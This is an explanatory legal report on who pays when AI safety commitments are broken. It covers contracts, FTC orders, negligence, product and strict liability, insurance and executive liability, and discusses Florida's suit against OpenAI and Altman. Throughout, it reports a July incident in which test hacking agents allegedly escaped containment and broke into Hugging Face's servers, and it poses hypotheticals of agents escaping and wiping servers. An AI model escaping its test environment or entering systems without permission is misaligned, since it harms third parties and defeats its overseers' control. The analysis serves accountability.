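Purchasing contracts work only if the buyer insists on safety terms. An agency that mainly wants a powerful model quickly may ask for few. The terms may also be secret. Not For Private Gain has called on OpenAI to reveal whether its safety committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

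### Customer contracts

A large private customer can negotiate similar terms. A bank could require a developer to report any escape within three days, let the bank's experts inspect its test records, and refund the bank if it ends the contract because of a breach. A small business usually has to accept the developer's standard terms.

Standard terms often protect the developer in two ways. One clause makes the written contract the entire agreement, so it is hard for a customer to rely on a promise in a blog post. Another caps the developer's liability, often at the fees the customer paid in the previous year. If a bank pays $2 million a year and loses $30 million because of a broken safety promise, it may recover only $2 million. A careful customer would attach the safety framework to the contract, specify which version applies, and exclude serious safety breaches from the cap.

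### Consent orders

When a company settles with the FTC, it usually accepts a consent order, often without admitting wrongdoing. The order has the force of law, and the maximum penalty for breaking it has been $53,088 per violation since January 2025. If the company's failure to obey continues, each day counts as a separate violation.

Twitter accepted an order in 2011 that barred it from misleading users about how it protected their private information. The government later alleged that Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used that information to target advertisements. More than 140 million users had provided it. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million for breaking the order.

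Counting violations by the day would produce a much smaller penalty. If a developer skipped eight weeks of testing that an order required, 56 daily violations would cost it at most about $3 million, far less than the $50 million that an eight-week delay cost the company in the earlier example.

Consent orders also depend on the agency's continued support, because the agency can cancel an order even though the company cannot do so on its own. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a year-old order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, after the Trump administration told the agency to review orders that might burden AI innovation.

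### Clauses an enforceable agreement needs

An authority can get strong clauses only when the company needs something from it, such as permission for a restructuring, a large contract or the end of a lawsuit. Nobody offered the signatories of the White House Accord anything similar in return for binding terms. The table contains suggested wording for a state with this kind of bargaining power over a developer.

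| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Exchange | The state will not oppose the restructuring, and in return the company accepts the duties below. |
| Scope | These duties cover every model the company trains, including prototypes and internal tests. |
| Approval | The safety committee must approve in writing any hacking test that runs with safeguards off. |
| Notice | The company must tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning that a model has left its test environment. |
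| Inspection | The attorney general's experts may examine test records at any time, at the company's expense. |
| Changes and duration | These duties survive a sale or stock-market listing, and the company may weaken them only with the attorney general's written consent. |
| Who can enforce | The attorney general may sue, and so may any organisation whose systems a model enters without permission. |
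| Time limit | A claimant has three years to sue from the day the company discloses the breach. |
| Remedy | The company must suspend similar tests until an independent expert confirms that it has fixed the problem. |

The enforcement clause would give a company like Hugging Face the right to sue that the residents lacked in *Martinez*. Developers would probably resist the clause because they could not know how many organisations might sue.

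A California court can refuse to enforce a large fixed payment, such as $10 million for each late report, if the sum bore no reasonable relationship to the loss the parties could have expected when they signed. This could be a problem for late reports, which may cause the state no measurable loss. Instead of relying on a fixed payment, the state could ask a court to enter the whole agreement as an order, so that a company that broke it would be in contempt.

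## Compensation when a broken commitment causes harm

Hugging Face never signed a contract with OpenAI, and it probably cannot enforce the agreements that OpenAI signed with California and Delaware. To recover its costs, it would have to rely on tort law, which lets people seek compensation from those who harmed them. A broken safety commitment can make a tort claim much easier to prove, but it is not enough to win one.

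### Negligence, step by step

In a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that an engineer will watch every hacking test. One weekend, nobody is on duty, and an AI agent escapes and wipes the servers of a delivery company, which loses $4 million.

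#### Duty

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes a duty of care to anyone whose body or property its activities foreseeably put at risk. The delivery company can therefore sue a developer it has never dealt with. The harm was also foreseeable. Two years before the Hugging Face attack, the article gave the example of a test in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes and damages machines around the world.

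The duty is much narrower for purely financial losses. If the agent had only looked at the delivery company's files, and the company had spent $4 million finding out what the agent saw, a court might dismiss the claim. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), considers a similar case in which a model repeatedly enters a database without damaging it, and concludes that existing tort law gives the owner no remedy. Hugging Face has a stronger claim because it had to rebuild compromised machines, and it could argue that the cost of forensic specialists followed from that damage.

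Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, wants courts to fill this gap by requiring developers to take care not to create agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate torts if a person did them. One of his arguments is that a company that made a voluntary safety commitment should not be able to deny that it owes potential victims a duty of care, since governments obtained these commitments partly to protect those victims and may have held back regulation as a result.

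Under this argument, the victim doesn't need to have read the promise, whereas many contract claims fail because the victim hadn't. But the White House commitments of 2023 did not cover containment during tests, so they support a duty over released models better than one over escapes like July's. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, a 2023 ruling by New York's highest court, may be more useful. The court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee, even though the loss was purely financial, because the bank allegedly had reason to know that he was a risk. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping, so a victim could make a similar argument.

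#### Reasonable care

Courts often decide what care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this test into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947).

Suppose monitoring costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 2% to 1%. The expected loss falls from $10 million to $5 million, which is more than monitoring costs, so it is careless to leave it out. A second team of monitors might cost another $2 million but cut the chance only from 1% to 0.8%. That reduces the expected loss by just $1 million, so a reasonable company could do without it.

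Juries rarely get such precise figures, but a safety commitment can partly make up for this because it is evidence of what the company thought reasonable. A developer that promised to have an engineer watch every test will struggle to convince a jury that monitoring was unnecessary or too expensive. Its framework may also list the dangers it was worried about, which makes it hard for the developer to argue that they were unforeseeable.

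In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car on an emergency call, California's Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Such rules are only evidence, so a company that promises more than reasonable care requires isn't negligent just because it breaks that promise. For example, a developer that promises three engineers but uses only one isn't negligent if one is enough.

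Courts also treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Following common practice is weaker evidence of care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner careless for not having a working radio. Most tugs had none, but a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. OpenAI's argument that every major lab has trouble containing its models could fail for the same reason if better containment was affordable.

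Breaking a safety statute can be even stronger evidence, but usually only if the legislature meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Senate Bill 53 is about catastrophic risk, so a company that lost $4 million worth of data might not be able to rely on it.

#### Causation and damage

A developer can be careless, break its promise and still owe no compensation, because a claimant normally has to show that keeping the promise would more likely than not have prevented the loss. In the example of the $500 million loss, monitoring would have cut the chance of the loss from 2% to 1%. If the loss happens without monitoring, the probability that monitoring would have prevented it is only 50%, so these figures alone would not be enough.

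A claimant would need evidence about the incident, such as logs of alarms that the agent set off for hours before it did any damage. The July attack is a good case for a claimant in this respect because it lasted for days and followed earlier warnings, so there was plenty of time for closer monitoring to make a difference.

Failing to take a precaution can also leave no evidence of what caused the harm. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened, and the Supreme Court of California made the hotel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A court might apply the same rule to a developer that failed to monitor a test. However, the hotel had broken a statute, and a court might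 not go as far when a developer has broken only a voluntary promise.

The table shows how the claim against the hypothetical developer would change with the facts.

| What happened | Did the developer break its promise? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody watched the test, and the agent escaped but harmed no one | Yes | No damages, because there was no loss |
| Nobody watched the test, and the agent spent two days working its way into the servers before wiping them | Yes | Damages, because an engineer would probably have stopped it |
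| Nobody watched the test, and the agent wiped the servers within seconds of escaping | Yes | No damages for the lack of monitoring, because an engineer could not have reacted in time |
| An engineer watched the test, but the developer had carelessly left the machine connected to the internet | No | Damages, because the open connection caused the loss |

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

The developer holds most of the evidence of carelessness, and a victim may struggle to find an expert to explain it. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers used to work for the AI labs, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to their models.

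Negligence law already has a solution for some cases like this. If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody was careless, because barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless somebody is. Ramakrishnan would apply the same reasoning to AI. If a model had clearly malfunctioned, the victim could take her case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

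He suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a serious crime or deliberate tort if a human did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or other people. A published commitment could help show what people were entitled to expect. For example, if a company advertises that its agent never spends money without approval, and the agent empties a user's bank account, it would be hard to deny that the agent violated a clear safety expectation.

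The July attack would probably qualify under the first definition, because breaking into a company's systems is usually a crime when a person does it on purpose. OpenAI might reply that its agents were supposed to hack, but the test called for attacks in a closed environment, not on Hugging Face.

One objection is that a careful developer can be unlucky. The weaker version handles this fairly well, since the jury may infer carelessness but doesn't have to, and the developer can show what precautions it took. Another objection is that victims who can win without investigating will uncover fewer of a company's secrets. Ramakrishnan answers that it would be unfair to make victims do extra work for the public's benefit, and that they still have a reason to investigate, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, for instance, his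 family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into a week to launch a model before Google's.

The doctrine is still a proposal, but courts might be able to adopt something like it without changing much. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone.

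### California's AB 316

A developer might instead blame the model, arguing that it acted autonomously. California bans this defence in section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, added by AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025. The bill's author wanted to ensure accountability after cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

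AB 316 removes a defence but does not make anyone liable. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. OpenAI could not argue that no human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but it could argue that no reasonable engineer would have expected them to find an unknown flaw and escape.

The foreseeability and autonomy arguments overlap, because a developer may say it failed to foresee an attack because the model acted on its own. A judge would have to allow the foreseeability argument without accepting the model's autonomy as an excuse. AB 316 probably changes little in most negligence cases, since the claim is about what people did before the model acted.

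### Product liability

If a toaster catches fire, its owner can claim compensation from the manufacturer without finding out which engineer made a mistake. She must show that the toaster was defective, meaning the manufacturer built it wrongly, designed it unsafely or gave inadequate warnings. In the United States, liability for building a product wrongly is strict. For designs and warnings, courts often ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have done better, which is close to a negligence test.

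American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

Even if every state treated models as products, this might not help Hugging Face. Product liability usually covers goods that a company has sold or distributed, but OpenAI was running the agents itself in a test.

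#### A model bill on defective AI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a bill that any state could adopt. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider the developer's safety protocols, its testing before release, and whether people could realistically have stopped the model in time. A skipped test could therefore count against the developer whether or not the company had promised to run it.

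Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for at least six years after deploying or releasing a model. If a developer could not produce these records, a court could assume they would have helped the victim. This may be the bill's most useful rule, because it would make it risky for a developer to destroy evidence or never collect it. However, the rule might not cover a prototype that the developer uses only in tests.

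Developers could object that "reasonable" testing is too vague a standard, especially since following industry practice would not by itself protect them. The institute could answer that carmakers and drug companies face similar uncertainty and still sell their products.

#### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that it also covers software sold on its own.

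Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported around August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had prepared drafts, and the remaining twelve had not published one. Some states will probably be late, and until they pass their laws, victims there normally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company.

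The directive helps claimants with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose documents and present them in an understandable form. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The claimant must still show that the defect or causal link is likely.

According to Reed Smith, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to discover the defect. AI developers may often rely on this defence, because nobody fully understands how their models will behave. Member states can limit or exclude it, and Finland plans to keep excluding it.

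The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) would not help a business like Hugging Face, because it compensates only individuals. Businesses have to use national law, and the directive leaves in place national claims based on contract or fault. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to litigate, with rules on disclosing evidence and a presumption linking a company's fault to what its AI did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

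### Strict liability for dangerous activities

American law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry a large risk even when people are careful, such as keeping a tiger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) that developing frontier AI belongs in this category.

Weil, a law professor, thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether she should have taken the trip. A court might ask whether a developer ran the standard safety tests, but not whether it should have trained such a dangerous model. If standard precautions are inadequate, a company could take all of them, cause a disaster and pay nothing. Under strict liability, it would have to pay even if it had taken them all, so it would have a reason to wait until it could make the model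 safer.

Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about negligence, arguing that courts can find that releasing a model at all was negligent if the remaining risk is too great. He also worries that strict liability would discourage useful features. For example, a model's ability to write code might help thousands of companies test their defences but occasionally help a criminal. The developer would pay for the harm from those crimes but capture only part of the benefit, so it might block the feature for everyone. Weil has suggested subsidising AI's benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not remove the incentive to block a particular feature, and that a more precise one would be very hard to administer.

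The benefit objection is weaker for tests like OpenAI's, because the public may gain from knowing how well a model can hack but not from an insecure test environment. Courts also usually refuse to apply this kind of strict liability to companies that only sell dangerous items, but OpenAI was using the agents itself in July. The attack is therefore a better case for strict liability than a crime committed with a released model.

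Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Van der Merwe and colleagues also find that courts hesitate to add activities to the list of abnormally dangerous ones. As more companies build powerful models, it will become harder to argue that building them is uncommon.

A legislature would not face these obstacles. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposed making frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause any of the following:

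- more than 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries
- at least $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The harm could come from one event or build up over 12 months. Universities, end users and businesses that deploy a model would be exempt. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

These thresholds spare developers strict liability for small accidents, but they create an odd boundary. A developer whose model caused $900 million in damage and no other listed harm would be liable only under existing law, but at $1 billion it would have to pay no matter how careful it had been. The Hugging Face attack would fall far below the threshold. The bill would also apply mainly to disasters so large that the developer might be unable to pay for them.

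### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Because a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, Weil proposes making it pay for near misses. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss in order to punish the defendant. Weil would have courts award them when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for both the victim's loss and the larger risk it created.

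Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, but a company and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion. The proposal works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

| Near misses for every catastrophe | Punitive damages needed for each near miss | Could the company and its insurers pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | Yes |
| 100 | $10 billion | Only just |
| 10 | $100 billion | No |

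The July attack could be such a near miss. But a court would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been, and Weil accepts that researchers still need to develop reliable methods for this.

Existing law is a bigger obstacle. In California, a claimant generally has to show malice, oppression or fraud to get punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, that limit would normally keep punitive damages below $50 million, far less than the $1 billion in the table. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Most of the risk that Weil wants to charge for falls on such people.

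A company that might owe $1 billion for a near miss would also have a reason not to look for near misses. Ramakrishnan considers this a problem with liability in general, because society relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models. He suggests that legislatures could add damages when a company fails to disclose a harm or to hire independent investigators. But he doubts this would be enough, and concludes that regulators also need the power to act before anyone is hurt.

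### When the company cannot pay

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm cannot pay more than it has, so it expects to pay only 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk, even though it would be worth spending up to $1 billion.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion in harm and can choose among three sets of safety measures. Of the last two columns in the table, one adds the cost of the measures to the expected payment, and the other adds it to the expected harm.

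| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to the developer under strict liability | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Comprehensive measures are best for society, but under strict liability the developer does best with basic ones. Under negligence, it pays nothing for a disaster if it took reasonable care. If courts accept advanced measures as reasonable, the developer can avoid liability by spending $50 million, less than the $60 million that basic measures would cost it. This supports Ramakrishnan's argument.

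But the cost-benefit test of care requires comprehensive measures, because the extra $150 million would prevent $800 million in expected harm. If courts require comprehensive measures, the developer would rather take basic ones and risk bankruptcy than spend $200 million. Negligence therefore gives better incentives here only if courts accept a standard that the developer finds worth meeting.

The largest developers are worth far more than $5 billion, but they don't hold all of that value in cash, and it would probably fall sharply after a disaster.

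### Compulsory insurance

Most American states require drivers to carry liability insurance, partly because many drivers could not pay for a serious accident themselves. A similar law could require a developer worth $10 billion to buy $20 billion of coverage. If its model caused $100 billion in harm, the victims would share $30 billion instead of $10 billion.

Insurance could also encourage care. If the chance of that disaster is 1% a year, the annual premium would be about $200 million before the insurer's own costs. If better monitoring halved the risk and the insurer could verify this, the premium should fall by about $100 million. The insurer might also require the developer to keep the promises in its safety framework, which would make them expensive to break. But if the insurer could refuse to pay after a broken promise, the victims would lose their compensation. The law should make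 the insurer pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

Insurance cannot replace liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that a developer that never has to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. If a law forced it to buy insurance anyway, the premiums would not reflect the real risk. That risk is also difficult for insurers to estimate, because there have been no comparable disasters and the models change every few months. And no insurer is likely to offer unlimited cover, so victims would still bear the largest losses.

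The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but it caps their liability. Kierans and colleagues see liability caps as a possible way to persuade AI companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. A company that wanted the cap would then have a strong reason to keep its safety commitments.

Weil opposes such a cap for AI because, although it might help compensate victims, it would give companies less reason to prevent disasters. He and Arnold also warn against protecting companies from liability in return for light measures such as publishing information, since companies would then have little reason to do more. A cap would do less damage if it were set at or above the amount the company and its insurers could pay, because victims could not collect more than that anyway.

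## When executives and directors are personally liable

When a company pays damages or a fine, the money comes mainly from its shareholders. An executive who approved a dangerous test may lose nothing, and may keep the bonus she earned for finishing it on time. Supporters of personal liability hope that executives will take more care if their own money, career or freedom is at risk.

By default, the company, rather than its managers, is liable. If a delivery firm's driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can claim from the firm and the driver, but not from the chief executive, who had no part in the accident. Few people would agree to run a large company if they could lose their homes whenever an employee made a mistake. The exceptions cover managers who took part in the wrong, committed a crime, or failed in bad faith to oversee the company.

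### Taking part in the wrong

In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the Supreme Court of California held that directors can be personally liable for ordering or joining in careless conduct, or for carelessly failing to deal with a danger under their control that they knew or should have known about. A woman in a housing complex had put up outdoor lights after a burglary, and the directors of the owners' association ordered her to take them down. To comply, she had to cut the power to her other outdoor lights, and an intruder attacked her that night. The court let her sue the directors personally.

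OpenAI resumed its hacking tests shortly before the Hugging Face attack, despite earlier warning signs. To sue an individual, a victim would have to find out who decided to resume the tests and what that person knew. Someone who read the warnings and ordered the next test could be liable along with the company. A more senior executive who had no reason to know of the warnings probably could not be held liable, so a middle manager may face more risk than the chief executive.

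### Taking part in a deception

Courts apply a similar test when the FTC sues over a deceptive practice. The agency can get an injunction against an executive who took part in the deception or had the authority to control it. Where the law allows the agency to make the executive repay customers, it must also show that the executive knew of the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected the deception and avoided finding out. In *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), a federal appeals court upheld a repayment order against two owners of a travel company who had known about customers' complaints.

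The FTC's case against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, involved something closer to a broken safety promise. Drizly told customers it protected their personal information. In 2018 intruders found login details an employee had posted online, and used the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency. Two years later a hacker stole data on about 2.5 million customers. The FTC alleged that the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, knew about the earlier incident but never hired a senior executive to take charge of security.

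Rellas paid nothing, but the FTC's final order of January 2023 applies to his future jobs. For ten years, if he runs a business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must make sure it has a security programme. One commissioner, Christine Wilson, objected to naming him because she thought the agency was second-guessing how a chief executive sets priorities. The case settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have proved its claim against him.

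Suppose an AI company's chief executive writes on its website that all hacking tests run offline. If her engineers have told her that some test machines are online, she has taken part in the deception and knows about it. If a press officer wrote the statement and nobody told the chief executive about the machines, the FTC might still get an order against her because she controls what the company publishes, but it would struggle to make her pay. An order modelled on Drizly's could require her to have an independent expert check containment at any AI company she later runs.

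### Florida v. OpenAI and Altman

Florida's lawsuit of 1 June 2026 is a much more ambitious attempt to hold an AI executive personally liable. Attorney General James Uthmeier called it the first state-led suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The suit concerns ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, not hacking, but the state relies partly on safety promises that OpenAI allegedly broke. Nine of the ten counts name Altman.

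| Count | Claim | What the state would probably have to show about Altman |
|---|---|---|
| I to IV | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, including the collection of young children's data | He took a direct part in the practice |
| V and VI | Negligence and gross negligence | He was careless himself |
| VII and VIII | Strict liability for ChatGPT's design and for a lack of warnings | He, and not only the company, counts as its maker or seller |
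| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | Nothing, because this count names only OpenAI |
| X | Public nuisance | He helped to create the nuisance |

The strict liability counts look weakest against Altman, because a chief executive does not normally make or sell the product himself. For the first four counts, the state can cite *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), a Florida appeals court ruling that allows a claim against an individual who directly participated in the wrongdoing.

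#### What Altman allegedly did himself

Some of the allegations are general, such as the claim that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. The most specific one concerns OpenAI's 2024 launch of its GPT-4o model. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI cut months of testing to one week so it could launch before Google, and that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The state adds that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems.

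Proving this would show that Altman took part in the decision and had heard the objections. The state would still have to connect his decision to a harm. The Florida Attorney General lists several people whom GPT-4o allegedly harmed, but the list does not include the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose conversations with ChatGPT prompted the state's investigation.

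In December 2022, Altman allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. In 2023, he allegedly told OpenAI's president that the company's lawyers had said a new model did not need a safety review. The general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". These incidents could help show that Altman knew about the safety reviews and was personally involved in them, although misleading a board does not in itself deceive customers.

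The state also cites Altman's pledge to give 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI. The team allegedly got 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest equipment. An investigator can check that number, but the state would also need evidence of what Altman intended when he made the promise.

Much of the material on Altman comes from press reports, especially a *New Yorker* article of April 2026, so the state will need documents and witnesses to prove it. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under Florida's statute, a violation is wilful if the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. It would take at least 500 violations to reach $5 million.

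#### The request for an injunction

On 28 September 2026 Florida asked for a temporary injunction against Altman and the five OpenAI companies. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six things the state wants the court to forbid:

- developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida
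- collecting data from Florida children under 13 without proper notice
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy, or failing to warn about its flaws
- claiming that ChatGPT has human attributes it does not have
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged

Uthmeier used Altman's warnings about AI as evidence. He said this was "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. This is an exaggeration, because Altman had called for limits on the whole industry, and supporting those doesn't mean agreeing to limits on OpenAI alone. But his statements are good evidence of what he knew. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people could control them, according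 to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*.

A court order against a company usually binds its officers too if they know about it. Naming Altman would matter more if he left OpenAI, because the order could still apply to him. The request to control model development has a bigger problem, because OpenAI is based in California and Tom's Hardware notes that injunctions under Florida's consumer-protection law are effective "throughout the state". Florida could more easily justify an order about how OpenAI offers ChatGPT to people in Florida.

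#### Rulings so far

The only known ruling in Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman is about which court should hear it. OpenAI had fought to keep the case away from a state jury (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). Federal judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 14 September 2026). She did not decide whether Altman had done anything wrong. No ruling on the injunction was publicly known by early December. Altman lives in California, so he could also argue that Florida's courts have no authority over him personally. The state's answer is that he directed conduct that affected people in Florida.

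Texas has since taken the same approach, and its attorney general sued both OpenAI and Altman on 23 October (Brewer, 2026, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The suit accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe without adequate safeguards, and seeks an injunction and financial penalties. OpenAI replied that it had worked with experts to improve ChatGPT and wanted rules for the entire industry (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). California, by contrast, named only companies in its suit over the Hugging Face attack.

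### Why computer-crime laws fit badly

Nobody faces prosecution for the July attack, although breaking into a company's servers is usually a crime. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only to a person who intentionally or knowingly accesses a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test in a closed environment. The company's AI agents found Hugging Face on their own, and a court cannot convict an AI model because it is not a person.

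In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread far faster than he expected and crashed machines across the United States. He argued that he had never meant to cause damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. By the same reasoning, an engineer who told an agent to attack Hugging Face could not escape liability by saying that the agent chose the method. An engineer who told it to attack a practice target has a much stronger defence, because they did not mean it to enter anyone's computers without permission.

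Earlier escapes weaken that defence, though perhaps not enough to defeat it. Suppose a company knows that 1 in 10,000 test runs ends in a real break-in, and an executive orders 100,000 runs. She can expect about ten break-ins, but that may not mean she intends them. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons calls this "statistical knowledge", and criminal courts generally do not treat it as knowledge that a particular crime will happen. For example, car executives are not murderers just because they know that some of their customers will die on the road. Ordering the runs could still be reckless, which would matter under a law that punishes recklessness.

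An executive faces greater legal risk if she hides what happened. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was already investigating the company's security. Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and have them sign a confidentiality agreement. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime, though he had nothing to do with the hack. Similarly, if an AI model escaped and an executive destroyed test logs after receiving a subpoena, she could go to prison even if the escape involved no crime.

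### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Under a few statutes, an executive can be guilty of a crime without intending it or even knowing about it. The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich managed a company in Buffalo that repackaged medicines and shipped some that were mislabelled or below standard. A jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, though nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that customers cannot check a medicine themselves and that managers are better placed to prevent mistakes.

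*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to a much larger company. Inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Its president, John Park, had received a warning but left the problem to a subordinate. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and a $250 fine. Prosecutors had to show that Park had the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. An executive can defend herself by showing that she was powerless to prevent the violation.

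The punishment can include jail. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two executives of Quality Egg, whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak. The government had no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

No AI law currently works this way. The doctrine applies mainly to statutes that protect public health and safety, such as those on food, medicines and pollution. Suppose Congress made it a crime to test an AI model's hacking ability on a machine connected to the internet. If courts applied the doctrine, a chief executive with authority over testing could be guilty even if she believed the machine was offline. If a contractor had secretly connected the machine despite her careful checks, she could argue that she was powerless to prevent the violation.

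California courts also use the doctrine in civil cases. In *People v. Roscoe* (2008), a state appeals court held two executives personally liable for about $2.5 million in penalties over underground fuel tanks. The attorney general could try the same argument under SB 53, saying that the law protects the public from catastrophes just as the fuel tank law protects it from leaks. Executives could reply that SB 53 imposes its penalties only on large frontier developers. No court has decided the question.

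### Proposals to extend criminal liability

Florida's prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the university shooting, separate from the civil lawsuit. In September, Uthmeier also called for criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, according to WLRN. Such a law would have to address intent, because most crimes require a guilty state of mind and no court has found that a chatbot has one. It also would not necessarily punish the people who run the companies.

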